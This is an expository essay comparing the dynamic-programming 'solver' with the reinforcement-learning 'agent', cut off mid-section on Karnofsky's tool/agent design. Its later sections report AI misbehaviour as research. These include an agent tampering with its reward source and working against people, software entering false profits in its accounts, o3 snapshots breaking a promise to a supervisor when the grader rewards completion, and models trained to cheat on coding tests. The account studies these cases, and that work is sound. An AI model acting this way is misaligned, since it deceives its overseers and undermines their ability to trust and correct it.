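Bad actions cost a learner more than they cost a solver. In Howard's example, each week of the wrong action costs 1 in the long run, and the solver calculates this without losing the toymaker any money. A program learning from the real business would need almost 300 weeks without advertising to compare the actions reliably. Those weeks would cost about 300, as much as the best policy earns in 150 weeks. In a simulator, they would take only computing time.

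Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, link this drawback to a difference between two research cultures. Reinforcement learning developed largely in simulators, where a program can make millions of attempts, often without safety limits. Control engineers, who call the "agent" a controller, design for physical machines. They put stability and safety first and regard the best possible performance as "often a luxury".

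Engineers still face the same conflict, though they have their own name for it. A controller's main job is to keep a machine steady, but it has to disturb the machine to get enough data to estimate its properties accurately. Many adaptive controllers avoid much of this disturbance by learning only what the task requires. The conflict arises from learning on the real system, regardless of what the learner is called.

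The manager could stop using a printed policy by ignoring it, but to stop software that acts, somebody has to disconnect it or change its instructions. Neither Howard's version of the MDP nor Watkins's includes these ways of stopping. A designer could add a "switched off" state, but would then have to estimate how likely the manager is to switch the software off. The reward also appears in the same place in both sets of equations, whether it comes from the accounts or from a designer's formula.

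*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a paper on game theory, distinguishes three ways two models can be related. They may be the same model under two names, a theorem may convert one into the other without changing the values or the solutions, or they may only look alike. In these terms, the toymaker's MDP and the MDP facing a toymaking agent are the same model under two names, so no theorem is needed to connect them. But Garrido-Merchán also separates planning with a known model from learning without one, and warns that a conversion that works for a planner may be useless to a learner. The two readings of the toymaker's problem differ in what the solver knows at the start.

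### Learning without acting, and acting without learning

People who call the solver an "agent" tend to confuse two changes. The policy comes from experience instead of a model, and software carries it out. Either change can happen without the other.

In the example of the shop that closes after three months, the manager looks up the month and the stock in the computed table and places the order. Calling the table an agent would add nothing, since the manager takes all the actions and nobody learns.

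The same table can be connected to a stock counter and to the supplier's ordering system. Each month the software then looks up one of twelve entries, just as the manager did. If the shelf is empty at the start of month two and the owner has just decided to close the shop at the end of that month, the entry is still "order two". The two items cost 8 and bring in only 6 on average after the holding cost, so the shop loses 2 on average. A manager with a printed table would simply not order, but the software will order unless somebody remembers to intervene. Calling the software an "agent" is informative because it identifies what places the order, but it would be misleading if it suggested that the software had learned anything about the shop.

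A clinical treatment recommender can have the opposite combination. The software learns from hospital records which doses have helped patients in a given condition, but it may never have given a patient anything itself, because it only shows suggestions to a doctor, who decides.

Q-learning permits this separation. Its update uses a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of who chose the action. A program that had only watched the toymaker for four weeks would have reached the same estimates as one that ran the business. But the proof of convergence requires someone to keep trying every action in every state. If the toymaker never advertises, the watching program learns nothing about advertising and can at most recommend trying it.

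Doctors may give higher doses to patients who look worse in ways that nobody writes down, and software that learns from their records may then estimate that high doses do harm. Rust had a similar problem with Harold Zurcher's unrecorded reasons for replacing engines. A recommender that learned by acting could vary the dose to measure its effect, but that would put patients at risk. In the equations, the "agent" is whoever chooses the dose, here the doctor. Calling the software the agent would hide the fact that the doctor can reject its recommendation.

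When a learned policy also acts, the two changes affect each other. The software's choices determine what it observes next, so a mistake can keep it from observing the data that would correct the mistake, as with the toymaker who never tried advertising. An analyst's old records can also have gaps, but the analyst's calculations don't create them. The word "agent" is most informative in this case because it describes one system that both produces its evidence and acts on it.

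Even then, the designer may end the learning before deploying the software. The policy is then a fixed rule, like the shop's connected table. If Q-learning has found the toymaker's best policy, nobody could tell from the policy alone whether Q-learning or Howard's method produced it.

### Twenty-six translations

Bertsekas's *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (2019) treats "reinforcement learning" and "approximate dynamic programming" as essentially equivalent names. It lists 26 translations for readers who know only one vocabulary, and a selection follows. Bertsekas published an earlier version of the list in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

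| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control |
|---|---|
| Environment | System |
| Agent | Decision maker or controller |
| Reward of a stage | Cost of a stage, with the opposite sign |
| Prediction | Policy evaluation |
| Self-learning, or self-play in games | Solving the problem with some form of policy iteration |
| Planning | Solving the problem with a known mathematical model |
| Learning | Solving the problem without an explicit mathematical model |

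The best evidence for this view is that results carry over from one column to the other. If the toymaker writes every reward as a cost and minimises instead of maximising, the best policy stays the same. Watkins could build a theory of learning on a 1962 book about dynamic programming because its equations already applied to learning.

The last two rows, "planning" and "learning", differ from the others. Both terms have translations, but the translations describe people with different information. A toymaker who knows that advertising works 80 per cent of the time can find the best policy in an afternoon, while one who doesn't know may need years. Bertsekas's list includes this difference but doesn't emphasize it.

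Bertsekas's list translates "agent" as "decision maker". In Howard's example, the decision maker was the toymaker, and the solver only did the calculations. By that list, then, "agent" is a new name for the toymaker rather than the solver. Software later took over both roles, and no single word from 1960 covers that combination.

### American and British English

Powell (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, recalls comparing approximate dynamic programming and reinforcement learning to American and British English. Researchers in both fields began by approximating the value of each state, found that this often failed, and moved on to other kinds of policy. This shared history suggests that they were working on the same problem.

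But Powell does think that the choice of language matters. Powell attributes reinforcement learning's use of MDP notation to historical accident and argues that the notation hides information a modeller needs. For example, listing a shop's four states and their transition probabilities doesn't show that the states are stock levels or that the randomness comes from customers. Powell recommends writing down the variables, the decisions and the incoming information before choosing a method, and sums this up as "Model first, then solve". This criticism applies equally to the operations researchers who used the notation first, so it does not distinguish the solver from the agent.

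Powell's own framework includes beliefs in the state, which gives a stronger argument that learning and planning are the same activity. Suppose a toymaker can sell a familiar toy, which earns 5 a week, or a new one, which is equally likely to earn 8 every week or nothing. One week of sales shows whether the new toy is good or bad. The state is the number of weeks left and whether the new toy is untested, known to be good or known to be bad.

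With one week left, the familiar toy is better because it earns 5, while the new one earns only 4 on average. With two weeks left, trying the new toy earns 16 if it is good. If it is bad, the toymaker earns nothing in the first week, then switches back and earns 5. The average is 10.5, compared with 10 for selling the familiar toy twice. An analyst can therefore work out on paper, before the first sale, when the toymaker should experiment and how to respond to the result. The policy still learns, in the sense that its later actions depend on what the toymaker has found out.

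This works because the analyst could list the possibilities beforehand and put a probability on each, neither of which Q-learning requires. The state also grows quickly when there is more to learn. In Howard's example, a toymaker who knew none of the four chances of success would need a state recording how often each action had succeeded and failed. Learning from experience can therefore be a form of planning in principle, but for most businesses the planning problem would be far too large to solve.

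### How Sutton and Barto include the solver

Sutton and Barto also stress the common ground, but start from reinforcement learning. They define a reinforcement learning method as any effective way of solving a reinforcement learning problem, so dynamic programming counts. They admit that it feels slightly unnatural to include methods that require complete knowledge of the system. They include them because many of these methods approach the answer by successive corrections, as learning methods do, and because the theories for complete and incomplete knowledge are too closely related to separate.

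They also name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important distinguishing features of reinforcement learning. Howard's method handles delayed reward, since the relative values measure later benefits. It involves no trial and error in the world, yet it still belongs to their subject. If a clerk carrying out policy iteration with a desk calculator is doing reinforcement learning, then calling something reinforcement learning no longer implies that it learns.

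Their reason for starting with a whole agent is better than their definition. They object that other researchers studied planning without asking where the model would come from or how planning would fit into decisions made in real time. Howard's equations do leave these questions out. The analyst had to estimate the 0.8, and someone would have had to notice that it had fallen to 0.6, but neither task was part of the method. A researcher who describes an agent that must do everything itself has to deal with both.

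### Still a solver?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that the field has studied agents much. The MDP is a standard mathematical model of an environment, but they find no clear equivalent for an agent. Q-learning does not qualify, because it is one method an agent might use and not a general account of what an agent is. In their view, researchers concentrate on environments and treat the agent as "essentially the means to deliver a solution to an MDP". That is very nearly a definition of Howard's solver, so if they are right, much of the field renamed the solver without changing its role.

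They call this habit the first dogma. The second is the assumption that learning ends when the learner has found a solution, much as Howard's solver stops when no action changes. Reinforcement learning researchers often look for proofs that a method converges to the best policy, after which it has nothing left to learn. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would prefer more work on agents that go on adapting. (Their third dogma concerns reward.)

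Suppose the toymaker's customers tire of advertisements, and the chance that advertising keeps a toy successful falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The old policy now earns about 0.73 a week, while research without advertising would earn 1.42. A fixed policy would keep earning the lower amount whether a solver or a learner produced it.

A program that is still learning may not do much better. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the conditions for convergence on a fixed problem, but they make the program slow to adapt when the problem changes, because they give every past week equal weight. After 1,000 weeks of advertising, the estimate would need another 1,000 weeks to move halfway to its new value, even if the values of next week's toys stayed the same. A constant step size of 0.1 would move it more than halfway in seven weeks, but the estimate would never settle.

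One objection to the first dogma is that researchers have proposed models of agents for decades. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan themselves cite Marcus Hutter's universal model from 2000, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions. The field still lacks agreement on a single model, though Abel and his colleagues report that recent proposals have much in common.

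The field may also not need a standard model of the agent. Howard's proof does not depend on who does the arithmetic, and Arizona's engineers could plan road maintenance without a theory of highway departments. A standard model of the problem lets people compare very different methods on equal terms. This argument works when the question is which policy is best, but it is less convincing for questions about the agent itself, such as how much memory it needs or where it ends and its environment begins.

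Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept much of the criticism but point out that it never defines "adaptation". They take their definition from evolution, which makes organisms better suited to the conditions they face and also keeps producing new kinds of organism with new ways of living. A toymaker who adjusts the advertising budget is only getting better suited to existing conditions, while one who starts making bicycles has changed the states and actions, which is a change that no method working within a fixed MDP could have found.

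### Does agency depend on where one stands?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on choices made before judging it. They start from a common philosophical definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that judging any of these conditions requires a prior choice, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame. The shop's connected table can pass or fail each condition depending on that choice.

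| Condition | The software passes if an observer... | It fails if an observer... |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | draws a line around the software and its stock counter | treats it as one part of the shop, like the till |
| Source of action | considers only stock counts and orders | also considers the analyst who wrote the table |
| Goal | accepts any goal that fits its orders | accepts a goal only if it helps to predict the orders |
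| Adaptation | counts any order that varies with the stock | requires a change in the order for the same month and stock |

The condition about goals is easy to meet if any goal will do. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which an observer can describe as having the goal of doing so. A reward of zero for everything is also consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

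Whether software counts as adapting depends on what the observer records. Someone who saw only the shelf would see the software order three items when the shelf was empty in month one, two in month two and none in month three, and might think it had learned caution. Recording the month as well would show that the software follows a fixed table. Even a Q-learning program, which does learn, follows one unchanging rule if the observer counts its stored estimates as part of the state.

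Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or give a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose between frames. One candidate criterion, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is usefulness. It makes sense to call something an agent if doing so helps to predict what it does. This hardly helps with the connected table, because its twelve entries are already enough to predict everything it does.

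Some facts about the software don't depend on whether anyone considers it an agent. If it orders two items for a shop that is about to close, the shop spends 8 either way. Most rows of the comparison between planning tool and agent concern such facts, like who places an order and who can cancel it, so people can settle them without first agreeing on what agency is.

The solver came to be called an agent partly because reinforcement learning researchers drew the agent's boundary around the software alone. In 1960, Howard's toymaker, analyst and solver together already formed a system that gathered data, worked out a policy, acted, collected the reward and revised its estimates when things changed. On most views, that whole system was a learning agent.

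Hamidi and Deacon think that an agent must have norms of its own, so that things can go well or badly for the agent itself. They reject the idea that agency lies in an observer's description. A program whose reward comes from an engineer has only "borrowed" norms. Their minimal example of a system with its own norms is a hypothetical chemical system in which one process makes catalysts and another builds a container around them. Either process alone would use up its materials and stop, as a candle does. Together, each maintains the conditions the other needs, and the system can repair and reproduce itself. Its success or failure is whether it persists, which no designer has to specify.

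By this standard the toymaker is an agent, but neither the shop's table nor any learning program with an engineered reward is. Hamidi and Deacon present the standard as necessary for a theory of agency but not sufficient for one that covers people, and they concede that they have not shown how such a process would work in a brain. The standard gives "agent" a firm meaning, but it also puts software that spends the shop's money in the same class as a printed table that cannot. The word has long had a more modest use in commerce. An estate agent sells a house for a price that the owner wants, and people call the seller an agent because the goal belongs to somebody else.

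## Is the agent's reward still the manager's objective?

An estate agent who is unsure what the owner wants can ask, but software that runs a business normally has only its reward to go by. In operations research, the reward r(x, a) was an entry in the analyst's model that represented the client's money. In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the reward is a signal, a single number the agent receives from its environment at every step. The agent's sole objective is to maximise the total, and Sutton and Barto describe it as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives".

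The equations are the same for the manager's reward entry and the agent's reward signal, so the same mistake in either leads to the same policy, but a manager in 1960 had a better chance of catching it.

### The shop without a holding cost

Solvers were maximising the wrong objective long before anyone called them agents. In the example of the shop that closes after three months, each item on the shelf costs the shop 1 a month. Suppose the analyst forgets this holding cost and gets everything else right. The solver then produces this table, with the faulty model's predicted profits in brackets.

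| Items on the shelf | Month one | Month two | Month three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Order 3 (10.25) | Order 3 (5.5) | Order 0, 1 or 2 (0) |
| 1 | Order 2 (12.25) | Order 0 or 2 (7.5) | Order nothing (6) |
| 2 | Order nothing (16.38) | Order nothing (13) | Order nothing (8) |
| 3 | Order nothing (20.25) | Order nothing (15.5) | Order nothing (8) |

With one item on the shelf in month one, the correct policy is to order nothing, which earns 8.06. In the faulty model, ordering two more is worth 12.25 and ordering nothing is worth 12, so its policy is to order two. Three items on the shelf are really worth 14.19, and the order costs 8, so the shop earns at most 6.19. It earns only 5 if the solver always picks the larger order when two orders are equally good.

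The manager would see this table before spending anything. Someone who pays for the storeroom might well ask why a shop with stock should buy more, or why the predicted profit is so high. The manager could still miss the mistake, because the two policies often agree. A shop that starts with an empty shelf orders three items under either model. If the solver picks the smaller order in a tie, the shop then orders nothing more and earns 4.19, the most it can. Only a shop that opens with one item, or sells out early, would lose money.

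### When the reward is a signal

Now suppose a Q-learning program runs the shop, and the designer calculates its reward from the till and the supplier's invoices. If head office pays for storage, the reward leaves out that cost. The program will converge on the faulty table, and the proof of convergence still holds, because the estimates are correct for the reward it receives. More experience makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct the omission. The manager may never see a table, and the losses appear in an account that the program doesn't read.

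A measured reward signal can also be better than a reward written into a model. If the reward is the monthly change in the shop's bank balance, it includes storage charges even if the designer has never thought about them. A learner can therefore work without the list of costs that an analyst has to draw up in advance, as long as the measurement includes them. But the bank balance doesn't reflect lost goodwill until customers have gone elsewhere.

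In a 2019 article on his forty years in the field, Barto treats the reward function as another setting the designer must choose at the start. Success depends on how well it expresses the designer's goal and measures progress towards it. He warns that any optimisation method can produce unexpected results, and compares the danger to that in the story of King Midas, whose wish turned his food and his daughter to gold. In *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes on Markov decision processes, Van Roy (2025) uses the same story to introduce *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high stated reward while doing badly at what its designer wanted.

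Barto considers this literalness less of a problem in simulators, where most of the best-known applications had run until then. For software that learns in the real world, he recommends building on the practice of control engineers, who have long had to deal with controllers that could do unacceptable damage. He is also somewhat reassured that engineers and architects have used optimisation safely for centuries.

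Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to reward the result they want, not the steps they expect to lead to it. For example, a chess program should receive a reward only for winning. If it also receives one for taking pieces, it may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

### When a different reward works better

That advice suits an agent that can work out the steps for itself. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the designer's goal from the agent's reward, and they developed the idea further with Jonathan Sorg. The goal is a score F for everything that happens during the agent's life. The designer's task is to find the reward r that makes

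E[ F(history of an agent that learns from r) ]

as large as possible, averaged over the environments that the agent may face. They called this the *optimal reward problem*. F itself might seem the obvious choice for r, but for an agent with little time to learn or little ability to plan, another reward can produce a higher F. In one of their simulations, a creature on a grid scored points only for time when it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best reward also paid it for not being thirsty.

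Howard's toymaker gives a simpler case. Suppose the software running the business looks only one week ahead. If its reward is profit, it never pays for advertising or research, and the toymaker earns an average of 1 a week. Suppose the designer then adds a bonus of 10 whenever next week's toy is successful. The designer has done the long-term planning for the software, because 10 is the relative value of a successful toy. The software's scores are therefore the same as in Howard's improvement step, so it chooses both kinds of spending, and the toymaker earns an average of 2 a week.

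The same bonus can mislead software that plans further ahead. Suppose advertising and research each cost 5 instead of 2, so that neither is worth buying. The short-sighted software still makes the right choice, because raising the chance of a bonus of 10 by 0.3 is worth only 3. Far-sighted software counts the bonus on top of the future profits that a successful toy brings, so it buys both advertising and research. Its average reward rises from 5.44 to 6.78 a week, while the toymaker's average profit falls from 1 to −1.

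Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a fix for this in 1999. The designer adds the bonus of 10 for a successful toy next week but subtracts 10 in every week that starts with one. Over time the additions and subtractions cancel, so they don't affect far-sighted software's choices. The bonus still affects the short-sighted software's choices, because the 10 subtracted this week is the same whatever the software does.

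The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the goal. An analyst in 1960 had no reason to use anything but the client's money as the reward, because Howard's method accounted for consequences as far ahead as necessary. An agent's designer may have good reason to choose a reward that differs from the manager's objective, but someone must then keep checking the results against that objective.

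### Software that doubts its reward

Another approach is for the software to treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) call this *inverse reward design*. They assume that designers choose a reward that works well in the situations they have in mind, so the reward reveals little about other situations. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward r* | stated reward r) ∝ P(r | r*) · P(r*)

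where P(r | r*) is larger the better the behaviour that r produces in the designer's tests scores under r*. In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that took its reward literally might walk through. Theirs treats the cost of lava as unknown and, if it plans cautiously, goes around.

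Suppose the designer of the shop's software tested it only in shops that opened with empty shelves. There, a reward with the holding cost and one without it led to the same orders, so the designer had no reason to notice the omission. When the software runs a shop that opens with one item on the shelf, it should allow for either reward being the intended one. The table shows the expected profits if somebody settles which one is intended before month two.

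| Order in month one | If storage is free | If storage costs 1 per item |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 8.06 |
| Two items | 12.25 | 6.19 |

Ordering two gains 0.25 if storage is free and loses 1.88 if it isn't. The software should therefore order nothing if its estimated probability of a storage cost is above about 12 per cent.

The shop's software could also ask the manager. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot both act and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. If the shop's software considers the two possibilities equally likely, an answer from the manager is worth 0.125, because half the time it would lead to an order that earns 0.25 more. If asking lowers the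 manager's reward by less than that, the software should ask.

Q-learning's equations do not include the manager. In an assistance game, the manager is a player whose answers and actions give the software information about the objective. The manager's best action may also change because the software is learning from it. A storekeeper who would normally clear a small spill without comment might clear it conspicuously to teach the robot that spills matter.

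The designer can no longer leave a cost out of the reward by accident, but still has to supply a model of how the person's behaviour reflects what the person wants, and that model can be wrong. Harold Zurcher's engine replacements fitted both a far-sighted manager with one set of running costs and a short-sighted manager with another. Software that assumed the wrong kind of manager would infer the wrong costs, and watching him for longer would not necessarily correct them.

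### Can one number express every goal?

Both approaches assume that a true reward exists for the software to discover. This is a version of what Sutton calls the *reward hypothesis*, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Abel and colleagues discuss the hypothesis as the third dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, although they say it hardly deserves the name, since it was openly stated as a hypothesis from the start and led to much of the field's best work.

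In 2022 Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney worked out when the hypothesis holds. They interpret a goal as a preference ordering over possible outcomes. A reward captures the goal if ranking agents by expected total reward puts them in the same order as the preferences do. They proved that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. The first four are the ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility:

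- *Completeness*: of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the alternative is the same in both cases.
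- *Temporal indifference*: putting the same week in front of two different futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor.

Completeness rules out goals that have no common measure. Abel and colleagues borrow examples from the philosopher Ruth Chang, such as weighing happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast. Arizona's highway department avoided this kind of comparison by setting a standard for its roads instead of putting a price on roughness.

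Independence rules out some common attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but also prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so no assignment of numbers to sums of money can produce both choices. This is a version of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Some people think the choices are mistaken, while others take them as evidence against independence.

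The fifth condition is specific to decisions over time. Suppose a toymaker wants to use either advertising or research but never both, and doesn't mind which. A designer would need a reward that makes "advertise only" and "research only" the two best policies. But if both are best, advertising must score the same as not advertising when the toy is successful, and research the same as no research when it has failed. By Howard's argument, every combination of these actions is then equally good, including using both. No reward attached to the present state and action can express this toymaker's goal, because whether research is acceptable depends on what the toymaker did before.

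The designer can get around this by adding to the state a record of which kind of spending the toymaker has already used. This makes the reward hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also makes the state larger. Adding to the state does not help a manager who cannot compare two outcomes at all. Abel and colleagues want designers to know which of these conditions they are imposing, and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical rules.

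### Does training by reward produce a system that wants reward?

Even a perfect reward may not become the goal of the system it trains. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that researchers too easily assume it will. Turner mainly had in mind *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a neural network directly. After the network chooses an action and a reward arrives, the training program changes the network's settings to make that action more or less likely in similar situations. The reward determines the size and direction of the change. The finished network need not contain an estimate or any other representation of reward.

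On this account, reward strengthens whatever calculations led to the rewarded action. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may come to pursue tidy rooms, or rubbish in bins. If it is clever enough to understand its training, it has a reason not to press the button itself, since this would reinforce button-pressing and leave less rubbish in the bins. Turner accepted that a trained system could come to value reward, but denied that this was the natural outcome of training with reward.

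Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box whose screen displays a number for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the screen, or it is whatever number the camera sees. A sufficiently capable agent would think of both, and could easily test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If the agent then received the high reward, it would do best by keeping control of what the camera sees. Because people might interfere with that, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect the agent to act against them, probably with catastrophic results.

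The toymaker's software faces the same ambiguity if it can write to the accounts from which its reward comes. In every ordinary week, the profit and the recorded profit are equal. Suppose the software assigns only a 1 per cent chance to the hypothesis that its reward follows the record, and can enter a false profit of 1,000. The expected reward from the false entry is 10 in the first week alone, five times the usual profit.

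The two arguments are about different systems. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne start with an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans to maximize it. Turner asks whether training would produce such an agent. The shop's connected table fits neither description because it does not plan.

Q-learning falls somewhere between. It forms no hypotheses about its reward, but it chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. If "enter 1,000 in the accounts" is among its actions, the estimate for that action stays at 0 until the program tries it. With a step size of 0.1, a single trial would raise the estimate to about 100, far above the 22 for advertising a successful toy. A program that meets the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's proof keeps trying every action, so it is certain to find this one. Turner's argument works better for a network whose training never included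 tampering.

### Testing OpenAI's o3

Ordinary behaviour cannot show whether a system pursues reward, because a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend acts the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the scoring is right. For the same reason, nobody could detect the missing holding cost by observing a shop with an empty shelf.

The question is also distinct from that of reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward hacking as unintended action that earns high reward, and *reward-seeking* as reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. Either can occur without the other. A program in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points was hacking its reward, though it had no concept of reward. If a language model refrains from cheating on a coding test only because a grader might notice, it is seeking reward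 but behaving as intended. By these definitions, the shop's faulty table is a case of reward hacking without reward-seeking.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the results.

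The swap matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style might adopt it in the belief that users like it too. If R is the share of answers in a given style, the measure is

logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law.

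They first checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most tests, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way, and the training did move it towards users.

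The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a single run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the snapshots are not the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, copies of later snapshots sided with the grader more often, whichever authority opposed it. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the researchers could not establish why.

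In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants completion | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty |
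|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted completion rather than honesty about doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it learned anything from the documents, so learning that the grader wanted completion didn't make it dishonest. It began keeping its word after learning that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

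Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one feature of style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in another open model, Kimi K2.5. Training these models to hack their reward seems to have made them more responsive to their graders in general, though by very different amounts.

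These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a trained model contains no trace of the reward used to train it. They don't refute Turner, who claimed only that training need not leave such a trace. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. Their measure also cannot distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent takes control of the source of its reward, whereas the o3 snapshots in the experiment only adjusted their behaviour to what they had learned about the grader.

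In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo's training may have put less pressure on it to learn about graders than o3's did. The result is still a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

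### Which habits training favours

If some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't, designers need to know what makes the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The paper tests the framework on several training methods and models.

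A trait can spread although nobody rewards it. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at coding problems and solves 50 of them. It mentions the grader in 30 of the successful attempts and 10 of the failures, so in 40 per cent overall. If training makes successful kinds of attempt twice as common relative to the others, the share that mentions the grader rises to (2 × 30 + 10) / (2 × 50 + 50), or about 47 per cent. The biologist George Price gave a general formula for such changes in evolution:

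change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is the trait, w is how much selection multiplies each attempt, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to increase together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation to reinforcement learning. In its simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers made another trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation predicts. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however much reward it would have earned, which supports Turner's point about tampering that never occurs in training.

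*Physics of RL* hypothesises that variety in the training tasks is one of the pressures that favour reward-seeking. In its toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

A calculation shows why. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times more likely to use a habit suited to the task than to work out what the grader wants. Each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that works on that round's task. After 20 rounds on one task, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times more likely. If the 20 rounds are split evenly among ten tasks that each need a different habit, each habit's weight doubles only twice. Working out what the grader wants succeeds on all ten tasks, so its weight doubles 20 times and it becomes about 260 times more likely than the habit for any one task.

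This complicates the usual remedy for a reward that works only in the designer's tests, which is to add more varied cases. Testing the shop's software with one item on the shelf as well as none would expose the missing holding cost, because the manager could compare its orders with the correct ones. But adding more kinds of task to a language model's training may strengthen reward-seeking, and a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will pass all of them.

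## Does it matter whether the software advises or acts?

If a shop's software leaves out a storage cost, it will compute the same bad order whether it prints the order or sends it straight to the supplier. Printing the order gives somebody a chance to notice the mistake. Since 2012, people who worry about very capable AI have argued over how much a chance like that would help.

### A route planner for every decision

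The argument started with a review of the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Donors kept asking GiveWell, which evaluates charities, about the institute, and GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, gave his view in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute wanted to work out a safe goal for such a machine before anyone switched it on. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the goal, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design.

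Karnofsky described two kinds of program that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A *tool* then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and other actions that score well. An *agent* carries the action out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

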